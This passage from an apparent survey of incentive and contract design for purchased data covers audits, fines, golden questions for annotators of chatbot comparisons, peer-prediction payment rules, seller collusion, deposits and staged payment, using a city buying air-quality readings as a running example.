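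Litigation Letter's *Supreme Court curtails doctrine of penalty clauses* describes two disputes in which the court found that the clauses were not penalties. In the first, Mr Makdessi had sold shares in a company and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, the buyer could withhold the outstanding payments and buy the rest of his shares at net asset value. The second was about an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park. The first ruling is encouraging for a data buyer whose main sanction is to withhold payment. A court may be less willing to uphold a fine of $510 on an $80 file, because the fine is more than six times the payment, though the city could argue that it has a legitimate interest in deterring a fraud that it detects only one time in five.

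American law is less helpful to such a buyer. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, allows the parties to fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. This rule ties damages to the loss, although deterrence theory calls for a larger fine when detection is rarer.

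### A buyer that would rather not check

If the city announces that it will visit 20 per cent of owners and every owner believes it, every file is genuine. The visits then cost $6 per owner and find no invented readings. Once the files have arrived, the city can save money by cancelling the visits, and owners who expect it to do so will invent their readings.

Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, explains why a contract cannot easily hold the buyer to its promise to audit. If the audits are random, an outsider can hardly tell whether the buyer is auditing at the agreed rate. Even when an audit takes place, nobody may be able to tell whether the buyer put any effort into it. *Tight Samurai Accountant* avoids this problem by assuming that the parties can write the audit probability into the contract. Rewards for honesty strengthen the temptation to skip audits, because a visit to an honest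 owner would cost the city the $375 reward as well as the technician's $30.

A city that decides on each visit separately will send a technician only if it expects to recover the $30 cost. With the $510 fine, exposing an invented large file saves the city the $140 payment and brings in the fine, so a visit pays for itself if at least 30/650, or 4.6 per cent, of large files are invented. Without a fine, the share must be at least 30/140, or 21 per cent. The city will therefore keep checking only if some owners cheat, and a larger fine reduces cheating partly by making checks worthwhile when fewer owners cheat.

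One remedy is to have someone else do the checking. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government that cannot commit to an audit policy can do as well as one that can, if it delegates authority over tax audits to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable aggregate figures. The government does worse if it keeps the authority and commits itself directly to the same figures. The city might likewise pay an outside inspector according to the published number of visits, so that the inspector has no reason to skip a visit to save the city $30.

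### Checks and reputation in one contract

Dobakhshari, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *A Reputation-Based Contract for Repeated Crowdsensing with Costly Verification*, analyse a buyer who decides each time whether to check. A seller chooses an effort x between zero and a maximum x̄, at a cost of b per unit, and then reports the accuracy of the resulting measurement. Effort determines accuracy exactly, so reporting accuracy amounts to reporting effort. The buyer can pay C to learn the true effort without error. This check verifies, for example, how many measurements the seller took, but not the measured values.

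Dobakhshari and colleagues call this moral hazard followed by adverse selection, because the seller first hides the effort and then hides its result. Both happen after signing, and the buyer knows b, so the model has no hidden type of the kind a menu is meant to reveal.

Payment rises in proportion to the effort the buyer believes it is getting, from zero up to h for a report of x̄. A seller whom the buyer catches lying receives nothing for that report but owes no fine. Without verification, the seller makes no effort and reports the maximum. When verification is possible, the buyer would still save the checking cost C by not checking a seller that was certain to be honest, but the seller would lie if it knew the buyer would not check. A buyer that foresees this offers no payment, so the only equilibrium in which both parties act predictably is one with no trade.

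Trade requires both of them to randomise, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Take a single period. If the payment for true effort x is R(x), an honest seller earns R(x) − bx and a liar earns (1 − p)h. These are equal when

p = (h − R(x) + bx)/h.

A check costs the buyer C and saves it h if the seller has lied. The buyer is therefore indifferent when the seller tells the truth with probability

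q = 1 − C/h.

The full model also lets the buyer reward sellers it checks and finds honest, as in Mookherjee and Png's tax system, but here the best reward is zero. A buyer that can commit to checking may gain by rewarding honesty. If the buyer has not committed, a reward weakens its incentive to check, because it must pay each time it finds a seller honest.

Using the city's figures from the first-best benchmark, suppose the seller can take at most 100 readings, which cost it $1 each and are together worth $350 to the buyer. Let a check cost $20. The best payment is $100, which just covers the cost of the work, and the formula for p then gives 1, so the buyer checks every time. The city's earlier figure was 95 per cent, and it rises to 100 because lying costs nothing in this model. The seller still lies one time in five. Honest work and lying both earn it nothing, and the buyer checks only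 because some reports are false. The buyer's profit is 0.8 × 250 − 20 = $180 per period. If the buyer could commit to checking every file, adding one cent to the payment would make honest work the better choice for the seller, and the buyer would earn almost $230.

Dobakhshari and colleagues then add reputation over two periods. The first payment is R₁, based on the first period's effort, and the second is (1 − ω)R₁ + ωR₂. With ω = 1, the second payment does not depend on the first period. With a smaller ω, a seller caught lying in the first period also loses part of the second payment, so each check deters lying more. In the example, with ω = ½ and no discounting, the buyer needs to check only one first-period report in three, and the seller's honesty in that period rises from 80 to 93 per cent, while the second period does not change. In general, the seller may also work harder in the first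 period.

Yet the buyer's profit over the two periods falls from $360 to about $207. Only half of the second payment now depends on the second period's work, so the buyer has to double h to $200 to keep the seller working in the second period. First-period work that costs $100 then brings the seller $200 at once and $100 later. Dobakhshari and colleagues prove that ω = 1 is best for the buyer whenever bx̄ > √(C·S(x̄)), where S(x̄) is what the data are worth at full effort. This condition holds here, since 100 > 84.

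The proof covers only two periods and this particular average of past and present. It also assumes that the seller cannot lose the buyer's future business, which is usually what makes a good reputation worth keeping. Still, the result shows that checking less often does not necessarily benefit the buyer, who may pay more to avoid the checks than they cost.

### Questions with known answers

Buyers of labels, the human judgments that developers use to train AI systems, have a cheaper check than a technician's visit. They can mix in questions whose answers they already know, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who compare two chatbot replies and pick the better one. In one version of the model, an annotator judges a share θ of the questions carefully and picks at random on the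 rest. The company estimates θ from the golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

Their theory implies that the golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like all the others. Certainty lets the buyer offer a smaller bonus. Suppose that honest labelling costs an annotator $20 more than random clicking, and that the buyer uses ten golden questions. If careful people give the expected answer 95 per cent of the time, the buyer can set the pass mark at eight. A careful annotator then passes 99 per cent of the time and a random clicker 5 per cent, so a bonus of about $21.40 for passing is enough to make careful work worthwhile. If careful people give the expected answer only 60 per cent of the time, the best pass mark is six. Careful annotators then pass 63 per cent of the time and clickers 38 per cent, so the bonus has to be $78. Careful annotators would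 earn an average bonus of $49, although careful work costs them only $20 more than clicking.

Golden questions must look like the others because an annotator who recognises them can answer them carefully and click through the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues selected golden questions with the help of a reward model, a program trained to predict which reply people will prefer, and tried them on workers hired on the online platform Prolific. The golden questions revealed the workers' behaviour better than a traditional survey check, which gives respondents an instruction to see whether they are reading.

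The city's equivalent would be to buy readings from owners who live beside its official monitor, where it already knows the correct reading. But those owners can see the monitor and would know to be careful, so the city would learn little about the honesty of owners elsewhere.

### Labels without a right answer

Many comparisons between chatbot replies have no certain answer because reasonable people prefer different replies. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who often guesses. They calculate the smallest error that any test could achieve, even if it were given the exact share of people who prefer each reply. In three of four preference datasets, a reasonable error rate requires inspecting between 100 and 500 labels per annotator. In the fourth, the preferences are clearer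 and far fewer labels are enough. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would have to inspect a few hundred every week. A company that could pay for so many expert hours could have the experts do the labelling instead, but their work would also need checking.

The difficulty lies in how little agreement with an expert reveals. If an annotator is careful on a share η of the questions, the chance of agreeing with the expert is

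(1 + cη)/2,

where c depends on how strongly the expert and the population lean the same way. If careful people split 60 to 40 on every question and the expert does too, c is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. A perfectly careful annotator then agrees with the expert 52 per cent of the time, and one who flips coins agrees 50 per cent of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing the annotator some questions twice and checking whether the answers match. The formula is the same except that c becomes 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. With δ = 0.1, a careful annotator's answers match 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random clicking. The method needs no expert and does not depend on people agreeing with one another.

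The test assumes that careless annotators click at random. An annotator who always picks the longer reply would match every time without reading either one. Anyone using a consistent shortcut like this would earn the bonus with less effort than careful judgment takes. The test therefore suits tired or distracted annotators better than those who weigh pay against effort, yet the contract that the paper builds on it assumes the second kind.

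That contract analysis compares a bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with the share of matching answers. Annotators dislike risk and can choose any level of care. As the number n of monitored answers grows, the buyer's shortfall from the first-best shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and to 1/n under steady pay. Going from 100 to 1,000 monitored answers cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under the bonus and to a tenth under steady pay. The bonus does worse because annotators aim only a little above the pass mark, so they can still lose the bonus through bad luck, and the buyer has to compensate them for that risk. No contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/n.

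Both rates assume that the buyer can vary its payments widely enough to reward any level of care. They describe how quickly the loss vanishes when monitoring is plentiful, and are less informative for a buyer with a dozen test questions and a small budget.

### Automated scoring

If a program can score files for almost nothing, the buyer can check every one and does not need fines to make up for infrequent checks. Deterrence then depends on how often the program is right. With the city's menu, no fine and no false alarms, a program that checks every file deters sellers from inventing data only if it catches at least 95 per cent of invented files, the same figure as the visit rate required earlier.

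*LMM-Incentive* uses automated scoring to deal with hidden action on a platform that pays users for content. It proposes to have a large multimodal model, an AI model that handles images as well as text, rate what users deliver. In its illustration, an agent built on GPT-5 rates generated images for clarity and aesthetics after seeing a few scored examples, and prompts tell it to reason step by step. The platform offers a menu in which a user's type is their reputation φ, and a user who takes the item for that type gets a utility of

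fφR(φ) − κQ(φ),

where R is the reward, Q the quality of the content, κ the cost of quality and f a fixed weight.

The scores supply the values of Q in the menu, and an algorithm then looks for the best rewards subject to individual rationality and truth-telling. There is no obedience constraint, so the optimisation does not compare a user who delivers the promised quality with one who signs and delivers less. The paper argues that the platform can reduce moral hazard by using the scores to monitor effort. That could work if a low score cut the user's reward by enough, but the utility formula contains no such cut.

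The experiments leave this open too. They include two types of user, and a simulator replaces the AI scorer during training to reduce computation. The main comparison is between learning algorithms for setting the rewards. The proposed algorithm reached an average test reward of 21.75, compared with 20.63 for the standard version of the same method, and both results varied by about 16 around the average. No simulated user shirks, so the experiments cannot show how often the scorer would catch a user who made little effort or mark down one who worked hard, the two rates that the obedience constraint needs.

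In the paper, users can also make their content with AI tools or leave the whole job to an AI agent, so they can score highly for clarity and aesthetics with almost no effort. This need not matter to a platform that only wants attractive pictures. But a program that rates how plausible an air-quality file looks would reward carefully invented data, and a buyer could tell it from real data only by comparing the file with something outside it, such as the sensor's log.

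## Can sellers be checked against one another when nobody knows the truth?

A buyer who cannot inspect any of the sensors can still compare the readings that different sellers send. Two owners who carefully measure the same air will usually agree, while an owner who invents readings will match a careful one only by luck. Economists use the term "peer prediction" for paying sellers according to how their reports relate to other sellers' reports.

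Suppose owners now carry their sensors to places the city assigns, and two owners visit each place without knowing who the other is. Each reading records only whether pollution was high or low. As before, a genuine reading costs a low-cost owner $1 and a high-cost owner $2, and an invented one costs either owner 10 cents.

### Predicting the other owner's report

The simplest scheme pays both owners whenever their reports match, but it can give honest owners a reason to lie. Suppose pollution is high in 5 per cent of places and a careful reading is right 90 per cent of the time. Most "high" readings are then false alarms, so an owner who gets one should expect the other owner to report "low" 64 per cent of the time. This owner is more likely to be paid for reporting "low" too, and the city would lose the warnings it most wants.

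Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) showed how to remove this temptation in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The buyer uses each owner's report to forecast the other owner's report, and pays for the forecast's accuracy. It measures accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a type of formula for honest forecasting that Good, McCarthy and Savage studied. In the logarithmic version, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other owner's actual report.

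In the example, a report of "high" implies a 36 per cent chance that the other owner also reports "high", and a report of "low" implies a 10 per cent chance. An owner who saw "high" therefore scores −0.65 on average by reporting it and −0.88 by reporting "low". The owner need not calculate anything, but must trust the buyer to do the sums correctly and the other owner to be honest.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the incentive to be honest. The buyer can therefore scale up the scores until they cover the cost of the work. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always exists if the other raters also work, though it may have to be very large. An owner who reports "low" everywhere without looking scores −0.411 on average, only 0.0316 less than a careful owner. A genuine reading costs a low-cost owner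 90 cents more than an invented one, so each point must be worth about $28.50. A "low" report then earns $61 less when the other owner reports "high" than when the two agree, and few owners would accept that gamble over a $1 reading. Miller and colleagues compare three scoring rules for normally distributed data and find that the logarithmic rule has the least variable payments but no limit on the possible loss, while the other two limit the loss.

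The order of reports also matters. If raters report in turn and the buyer scores each one against the next, the last has no reason to be honest. The one before then cannot rely on the last report being honest, and the problem passes back to the first rater. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring the last three against one another in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all three have arrived.

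### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

To calculate these forecasts, the buyer has to know how common pollution is and how accurate careful readings are. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, need only rough limits on the first of these, because they give each seller several yes-or-no tasks and use the other tasks to estimate how often two sellers would agree anyway. In its simplest form, the rule has four steps:

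1. For each task, the buyer picks a second seller who did the same task and keeps the pairing secret.
2. The seller gains one point if the two reports match.
3. The buyer takes one other report from each of the two sellers, on two different tasks, and deducts a point if those reports match.
4. After doing this for every task, the buyer pays a fixed sum per point.

Suppose pollution is high in 30 per cent of places and careful readings are again right 90 per cent of the time. Two careful owners agree about the same place when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 per cent of the time. Each reports "high" in 34 per cent of places, so their reports on different places match 0.34² + 0.66² = 55.1 per cent of the time. The average score is the difference, 0.269.

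If both owners always report "low", they match on the shared place and on the different ones, and score zero. If only one always reports "low", the other is equally likely to match on the shared place and on the different ones, so the average score is again zero. Reporting by a private coin toss also averages zero. A low-cost owner who works therefore gains 0.269 points at an extra cost of 90 cents, so each point must be worth about $3.35 to cover that cost.

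In general, if the two owners are right with probabilities p and q, and pollution is high in a share h of places, the average score is

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)h(1 − h).

An owner's reward for being careful therefore depends on the other owner's care, and it is zero if the other owner guesses (q = ½). Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful work and honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no seller gains by being the only one to deviate. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays the sellers more. If there is even a small chance that a trusted and competent person also does each task, careful and honest work by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium.

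The rule also gives the city a payment that varies with the work, which its menu lacked. A high-cost owner saves $1.90 by inventing a reading, so the city could pay $7.07 a point under both of its original contracts, adding $4 to the total for 40 readings and deducting $50 from the total for 100. Honest owners would still average $80 for 40 readings and $140 for 100, as under the original menu. An owner who invented 40 readings would be paid $4 on average, which is what inventing them costs, and one who invented 100 would lose $60 on average. So no owner gains on average by taking the wrong contract, inventing readings, or both, provided that the city can collect the negative payments.

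Calibration also affects scores. If an uncalibrated sensor is right only 80 per cent of the time, its owner scores 0.202 when paired with a careful owner, a loss of 0.067 points. Calibration costs a low-cost owner 50 cents, so the city must pay $7.44 a point to make it worthwhile, and twice that for a high-cost owner. This works only if sensors' errors are independent. If damp weather pushes every sensor of one model in the same direction, two uncalibrated sensors may agree more often than two calibrated ones.

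### More than two answers

Real data often come on a scale, such as low, moderate and high, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can then give sellers a reason to merge neighbouring answers. Two sellers who often differ between "low" and "moderate" would match more often if both reported "low" whenever they saw either.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, measured how common this problem is in students' ratings of one another's work in online courses, using 325,523 assessments across 104 questions. The original rule's guarantee requires that one rater seeing a given answer makes every other answer less likely for the second rater. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three.

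Their own rule, Correlated Agreement, pays for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would produce. "Low" from one owner and "moderate" from another would then count as a match, so owners gain nothing by merging the two. They prove that no combination of strategies earns more than honest reporting, and that any strategy that ignores the evidence earns strictly less. The buyer needs to know only which pairs of answers are positively correlated, and can estimate that from the reports if there are many tasks. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) addresses the case where the buyer has only a few tasks to compare.

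### Agreement that needs no work

All these guarantees assume that a seller who makes no effort learns nothing about the task. But anyone can see house numbers. Suppose a group of owners agrees to report "high" wherever the nearest house number is even, which is like sharing one coin toss for each place. Their reports always match for the same place and match half the time for different places, so they score 0.5 with no effort, more than honest owners score.

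A public forecast serves the same purpose without any agreement. Suppose the weather service publishes a forecast for every place, and the forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows the average score and the average payment per reading, at $7.07 a point, before any fixed amount.

| What the two owners do | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both measure carefully | 0.269 | $1.90 |
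| Both always report "low" | 0 | $0 |
| Each tosses a private coin | 0 | $0 |
| One measures, the other copies the forecast | 0.202 | $1.43 |
| Both copy the forecast | 0.471 | $3.33 |
| Both copy the same coin toss | 0.5 | $3.53 |

The fourth row is the most troubling for the city. An owner who copies the forecast while everyone else works honestly gives up 47 cents but saves at least 90. To prevent this, the city would have to pay low-cost owners $13.39 a point and high-cost owners $28.27. If everyone copies, each owner earns more than if everyone worked honestly, and the files contain only what the city could have read in the forecast.

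The coin toss requires coordination, which secret pairing makes harder. If a share m of owners join a ring that follows the house numbers, and the city pairs owners at random, a member scores 0.5m on average, because a member paired with an honest owner scores zero. At $7.07 a point, a low-cost owner gains by joining once the ring includes about 18 per cent of owners. A high-cost owner, who is only just willing to work, gains by joining a ring of any size. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that sellers cannot collude because they do not know who their partners are. Neighbours who post in the same online group could still collude without knowing their partners, since the house numbers work for any pair of members.

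Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness is general. In their model, each person can get a useful signal through effort or a useless one for free, and everyone sees the same free signal. A student marking an essay, for example, can read it or just note its length. For every mechanism that pays on reports alone and works without knowledge of how the signals are distributed, there are situations in which some equilibrium other than honest work pays everyone more. This is because the buyer cannot tell which of the two signals the sellers are reporting.

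Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond that, under their rule, sellers have no reason to switch to another signal if honest reports earn more than that signal could earn at best. The condition is easier to meet when careful people agree strongly and the answers vary a good deal. It fails in the city's case, where honest reports earn 0.269 and the other signal could earn 0.5. For a yes-or-no question, it can never hold against a shared fair coin, which earns 0.5. That is the highest possible score under the rule, and honest sellers reach it only if they never err and half the answers are "yes".

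The experimental evidence is mixed on how often people exploit this. Gao and colleagues list three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one, from 2014, in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues observe that one of the favourable studies offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder, and they find the evidence that coordination matters compelling. A buyer who pays sellers for years should give the unfavourable result more weight than a one-off experiment would suggest, because sellers who deal with one another repeatedly have time to discover the easier strategy.

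### A few true checks

Gao and colleagues instead propose comparing a random selection of reports with those of a trusted evaluator and paying a constant amount for the rest. Each seller's pay then doesn't depend on what other sellers report, so honest work can be the best choice whatever they do. They prove that a buyer who also paid for agreement between sellers on the unchecked reports would need more checks, under a condition that all the applicable peer-prediction mechanisms they know of satisfy.

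The city has to check more readings when it uses peer payments, because those payments reward the coordination that the checks are meant to deter. Suppose that disagreeing with an inspector, who is always right, costs an owner $50 compared with agreeing. Copying the forecast makes an owner disagree 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, so checking a share s of readings costs a copier 5s dollars per reading. If the city pays a constant amount for the unchecked readings, this penalty exceeds the 90 cents that a low-cost owner saves by copying once s is above 18 per cent. If the city instead pays $7.07 a point for the unchecked readings, owners who all copy the forecast also gain 0.202 points on each of them. The city must then check about 36 per cent of readings for honest work to pay low-cost owners better than universal copying.

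Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort" at the scale needed. Their objection is strong when penalties are small. With a $10 gap instead of $50, checking could not deter copying even if the city checked 90 per cent of readings. But they compared checks with a peer mechanism whose sellers have no free signal to copy, and sellers of air readings, restaurant reviews or image labels nearly always have one. Gao and colleagues also report that a marking system with random checks worked well over three years in a large university class.

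The two methods can work together if the checks come first. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Teachers check the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn their marks by agreeing with the layer above. If the top layer works honestly, honest work is the best response in every layer below, provided every student knows which layer they are in.

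### Paying for numbers

Two working sensors almost never show exactly the same number, so a buyer checking numerical data from different sellers has to base payment on how close their numbers are. In *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014) study a statistician who buys data points to estimate an unknown relationship, such as how pollution falls with distance from a road. Each worker supplies one point and can reduce its random error by putting in more effort, but the statistician sees the number and not the effort.

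Cai and colleagues propose a "race for accuracy", in which each worker's pay depends on the other workers' data. The statistician can fit the relationship without a worker's point, predict that point, and deduct from the worker's pay an amount proportional to the squared gap between the prediction and the worker's number. If errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared gap is the variance of the worker's error plus the variance of the prediction. The worker controls only the first part, so their best level of effort is the same whatever the others do. They prove that the statistician can induce the efforts that minimise estimation error plus the cost of work, while paying no more than the cost of the work.

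The buyer reaches the first-best without ever learning the truth. This result relies on the strong assumption that the buyer knows how each worker's effort turns into accuracy, so no worker has a hidden type. Shnayder and colleagues add that the model leaves out misreporting and that the mechanism is vulnerable to collusion.

Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni (2018), in *Optimal Contract Design for Effort-Averse Sensors*, apply a similar idea to a network of sensors that measure the same quantity. Sensor i receives

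δ − γ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is its reading, ȳ is the average of all the readings, and δ and γ are constants that the buyer chooses. Suppose ten owners measure the same street, and spending a dollars on a reading gives it an error variance of 25/a. To induce each owner to spend $1, the city should set γ at about 4.9 cents and δ at $2.11. The average deduction is then $1.11, and each owner receives $1, just enough to cover the cost. An owner who spends only 25 cents has an error variance of 100 and ends up $2.25 out of pocket on average.

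Farokhi and colleagues prove that contracts of this form reach the required accuracy on the smallest budget of any contract the sensors would accept. Each sensor's best effort again does not depend on what the others do, even if one is faulty. The proof assumes independent errors and known costs. If all ten owners send the same invented number, every gap is zero and each collects $2.11, more than twice what honest owners receive.

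Payment by distance also gives an owner a reason to misreport. Suppose pollution averages 15 micrograms with a standard deviation of 10, and a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 5. An owner whose sensor shows 35 should expect a neighbour's sensor to show about 31, because a high reading is usually due in part to sensor error. The owner loses least on average by reporting 31. Miller and colleagues' method avoids this because the buyer converts a report of 35 into a forecast of 31 before comparing it with the neighbour's reading.

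*An Incentive-Based Approach to Distributed Estimation with Strategic Sensors*, by Dobakhshari, Li and Gupta, studies sensors that can misreport both their measurement and its accuracy. Paying for claimed accuracy alone would encourage sensors to exaggerate it, so the contract combines that payment with a deduction for distance from one "loyal" sensor, whose identity only the buyer knows. The sensors shade their reports as in the example above, but the buyer can undo the shading if it knows the distributions. When sensors have no prior idea of the likely value, they report their measurements truthfully. The best contract then pays nothing for claimed accuracy, because the buyer can work out how much effort the deduction will produce.

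Surprisingly, a noisier loyal sensor leads the other sensor's owner to work harder under the best contract. The city's official monitor could serve as the loyal sensor, but the model assumes owners don't know the loyal sensor's location, and they would know the monitor's. Dobakhshari and colleagues prove their results mathematically but do not test them on sensors.

Peng, Wu and Chen, in *Data Quality Guided Incentive Mechanism Design for Crowdsensing*, estimate quality from the reports alone. Their participants measure street noise with their phones, and a careless one may leave the phone in a pocket. The buyer first treats the most common reports for each task as probably correct. It then estimates how often each participant is right, gives more weight to the accurate ones, updates its estimate of the truth, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing. Participants are paid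 according to their estimated quality. In the paper's evaluation, the mechanism beat both ordinary data collection and a uniform price on service quality and profit. The method assumes that participants choose their effort independently and keep it steady for a while. If most of them leave their phones in their pockets, the buyer will mistake the muffled level for the truth and rate the few who take their phones out as inaccurate.

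*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) extends the comparison of shared and different tasks to numerical data. Because there are too many possible pairs of numbers to list, the buyer learns the scoring formula from the reports. The guarantee covers families of distributions that are simple enough to learn. The paper suggests that deep learning could learn the formula in practice but proves no guarantee for that case.

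### Paying the majority

Some buyers pay people who agree with the majority and penalise the rest. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, ask how large the rewards must be compared with the penalties. In their mechanism, the majority splits a reward pool and the minority splits a penalty pool. Some participants report what they privately observe, while others always give the answer that was more common beforehand.

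Larger rewards do not always help. If people who follow the common answer collect more of the reward than people who look for themselves, raising the reward makes looking less attractive. The ratio of rewards to penalties must then be low enough to keep people honest but high enough to get them to participate, and there may be no ratio that does both. For example, no ratio works with 11 participants, five of whom follow the common answer, and private observations that are wrong 45 per cent of the time.

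Another of their cases matches the city's figures, with ten owners, four of whom always report "low", pollution in 30 per cent of places and an error rate of 10 per cent. Their standard settings fail here, but the scheme can work if the reward pool is at least 1.4 times the penalty pool, leaving out the cost of effort. If looking costs 90 cents more than guessing, the reward pool must be at least $61 per place, even with no penalties, and a careful owner then collects almost $6 for a reading that costs $1. The scheme is expensive because an owner who always reports "low" is usually in the majority.

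Chen and Golab assume that honest participants outnumber the others and that nobody colludes. The first assumption rules out the outcome in which every owner reports "low", matches the majority and shares the reward. They test their formulas only with numerical checks.

### Sellers who hold back together

Sellers can also collude over how much work to do. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) studies two sellers whose outputs reflect their effort plus random noise. The buyer has a limited budget, so it pays less per unit as their combined output rises. Each seller's work therefore lowers the other's pay, and the two can gain by agreeing to work less, even if the buyer knows both their types.

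Suppose the sellers are identical, each with a type of 1 in the paper's units, and ignore the noise. Acting separately, each puts in 0.25 units of effort and makes a profit of 0.094. If they agree to cut back to one sixth of a unit each, each seller's profit rises by about 4 per cent to 0.097, while the buyer's falls from 0.25 to 0.11. Sellers with different types can also gain if the more productive one does all the work and pays the other to stay idle.

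Aguiar and colleagues show that the buyer cannot prevent collusion with a fixed contract if trading ends after a known number of rounds. If trading continues indefinitely, the buyer can average each seller's recent outputs and compare the average with what a competing seller would produce. When both sellers' averages are off, the buyer changes the payments to penalise the pair from then on. The chance of a false alarm shrinks exponentially as the buyer averages more outputs. If the noise ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and the buyer tolerates a deviation of 0.04, then 2,000 outputs keep that chance below 0.4 per cent per seller, while the colluders' shortfall of 0.083 is about twice the tolerance. The test works only if sellers cannot fake their outputs, because two sellers who invent their readings can make their averages match exactly what the buyer expects.

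## How do payment timing, deposits and reputation change what sellers do?

A check deters cheating only if the buyer can take something away from the seller afterwards. In the city's scheme, the technician visited before the city paid, so the city could withhold the money. If the city instead paid when the owner signed, and a technician later found invented readings, the owner would already have the money and the city would be unlikely to sue over $140.

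The city could ask for a deposit and return it at the end of the season unless a visit exposes a fraud. As before, a high-cost owner gains $130 by taking the large contract and inventing the file. If the city visits one owner in five, a cheating owner loses a fifth of the deposit on average, so the deposit must be $650 on a job that pays $140. A $510 fine was enough when the city paid after the visit, because a cheating owner who was caught also lost the $140 payment. At this visit rate, the owner must have $650 at stake when the technician arrives, whether in unpaid money, a deposit or a fine.

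Paying last therefore suits the city, but it exposes owners to cheating by the buyer.

### When the buyer cheats

If the city pays afterwards and alone decides whether a file is good, it can reject a genuine file, keep the $140 and use the readings anyway. Crowdsourcing researchers call this "false-reporting", and they use "free-riding" for a worker who takes the money without doing the work. According to *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2011), a worker paid in advance always gains by doing nothing, and a buyer who pays afterwards always gains by lying about the result.

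Deposits increase the buyer's temptation to make false accusations. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) study firms that cannot watch their workers closely. Workers may lack the money for a deposit, but Shapiro and Stiglitz argue that the more fundamental problem is that the employer can claim a worker shirked and keep the deposit. Outsiders usually find it even harder than the employer to see what the worker did. A city that holds a $650 deposit has more to gain from a false accusation than one that owes $140. A low-cost owner, who expects to earn $40 from honest work, would refuse to sign if the chance of wrongly losing the deposit exceeded about 6 per cent. A high-cost owner only breaks even, so would refuse at any chance above zero.

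Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the goods, solves part of the problem. The buyer cannot simply leave the bill unpaid, but if the money for a rejected file returns to the city, a false rejection still saves it $140. The third party may also have to judge the quality. *Keep Your Promise* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2015) designs crowdsourcing schemes against free-riding and false-reporting. Such a scheme can remove the gain from either if there is a trusted arbitrator, but otherwise it can only discourage them, and only while the other participants are honest.

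An arbitrator needs evidence to settle a dispute, and when the purchase is computing, it can get that evidence by running the job again. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020) describes a market in which the customer and the provider both post a deposit, which grows with the price of the job and must also cover the mediator's costs. The mediator runs a disputed job several times, and if the results differ, the customer forfeits its deposit for submitting a job without a fixed answer. If such a job gives its usual answer nine times in ten, ten runs expose it about 65 per cent of the time. The city's mediator can't measure last Tuesday's air again, so it would have to examine the sensor log, which might cost much of the value of an $80 contract.

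The city could also give up its gain from rejecting files by sending the payment for any rejected file to a charity. It would then save nothing by rejecting a file, whether or not the rejection was justified, so it would lose its financial reason to send technicians.

### Paying in stages

Paying in instalments limits how much either side can lose if the other cheats. Suppose the city pays $14 for each of ten batches of ten readings. If the city rejects a good first batch, the owner loses $14 and can stop delivering. But by the last batch, the city can withhold only $14.

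The city could instead let unpaid money build up, as employers do when they pay workers less than they produce at first and more later. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* (Akerlof and Katz, 1986) compares the unpaid wages to a trust fund that a shirker risks losing. The fund starts empty, so it can deter shirking late in a contract but not at the beginning.

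Suppose a high-cost owner delivers 40 readings in ten weekly batches and receives the whole $80 at the end. Each week there is a 20 per cent chance that a technician tests that week's batch, and an owner who is caught inventing data gets nothing. Inventing a batch saves $7.60, which is worth the risk until the owner has at least $38 to lose. At $8 a batch, the accrued pay passes $38 with the fifth batch, so the owner invents the first four and does the other six honestly. Data buyers have an advantage over employers here, because they can check a sensor log long after the work is done, while a foreman cannot inspect last month's effort. If the technician checks the whole log at the end, the full $80 is at risk for every batch.

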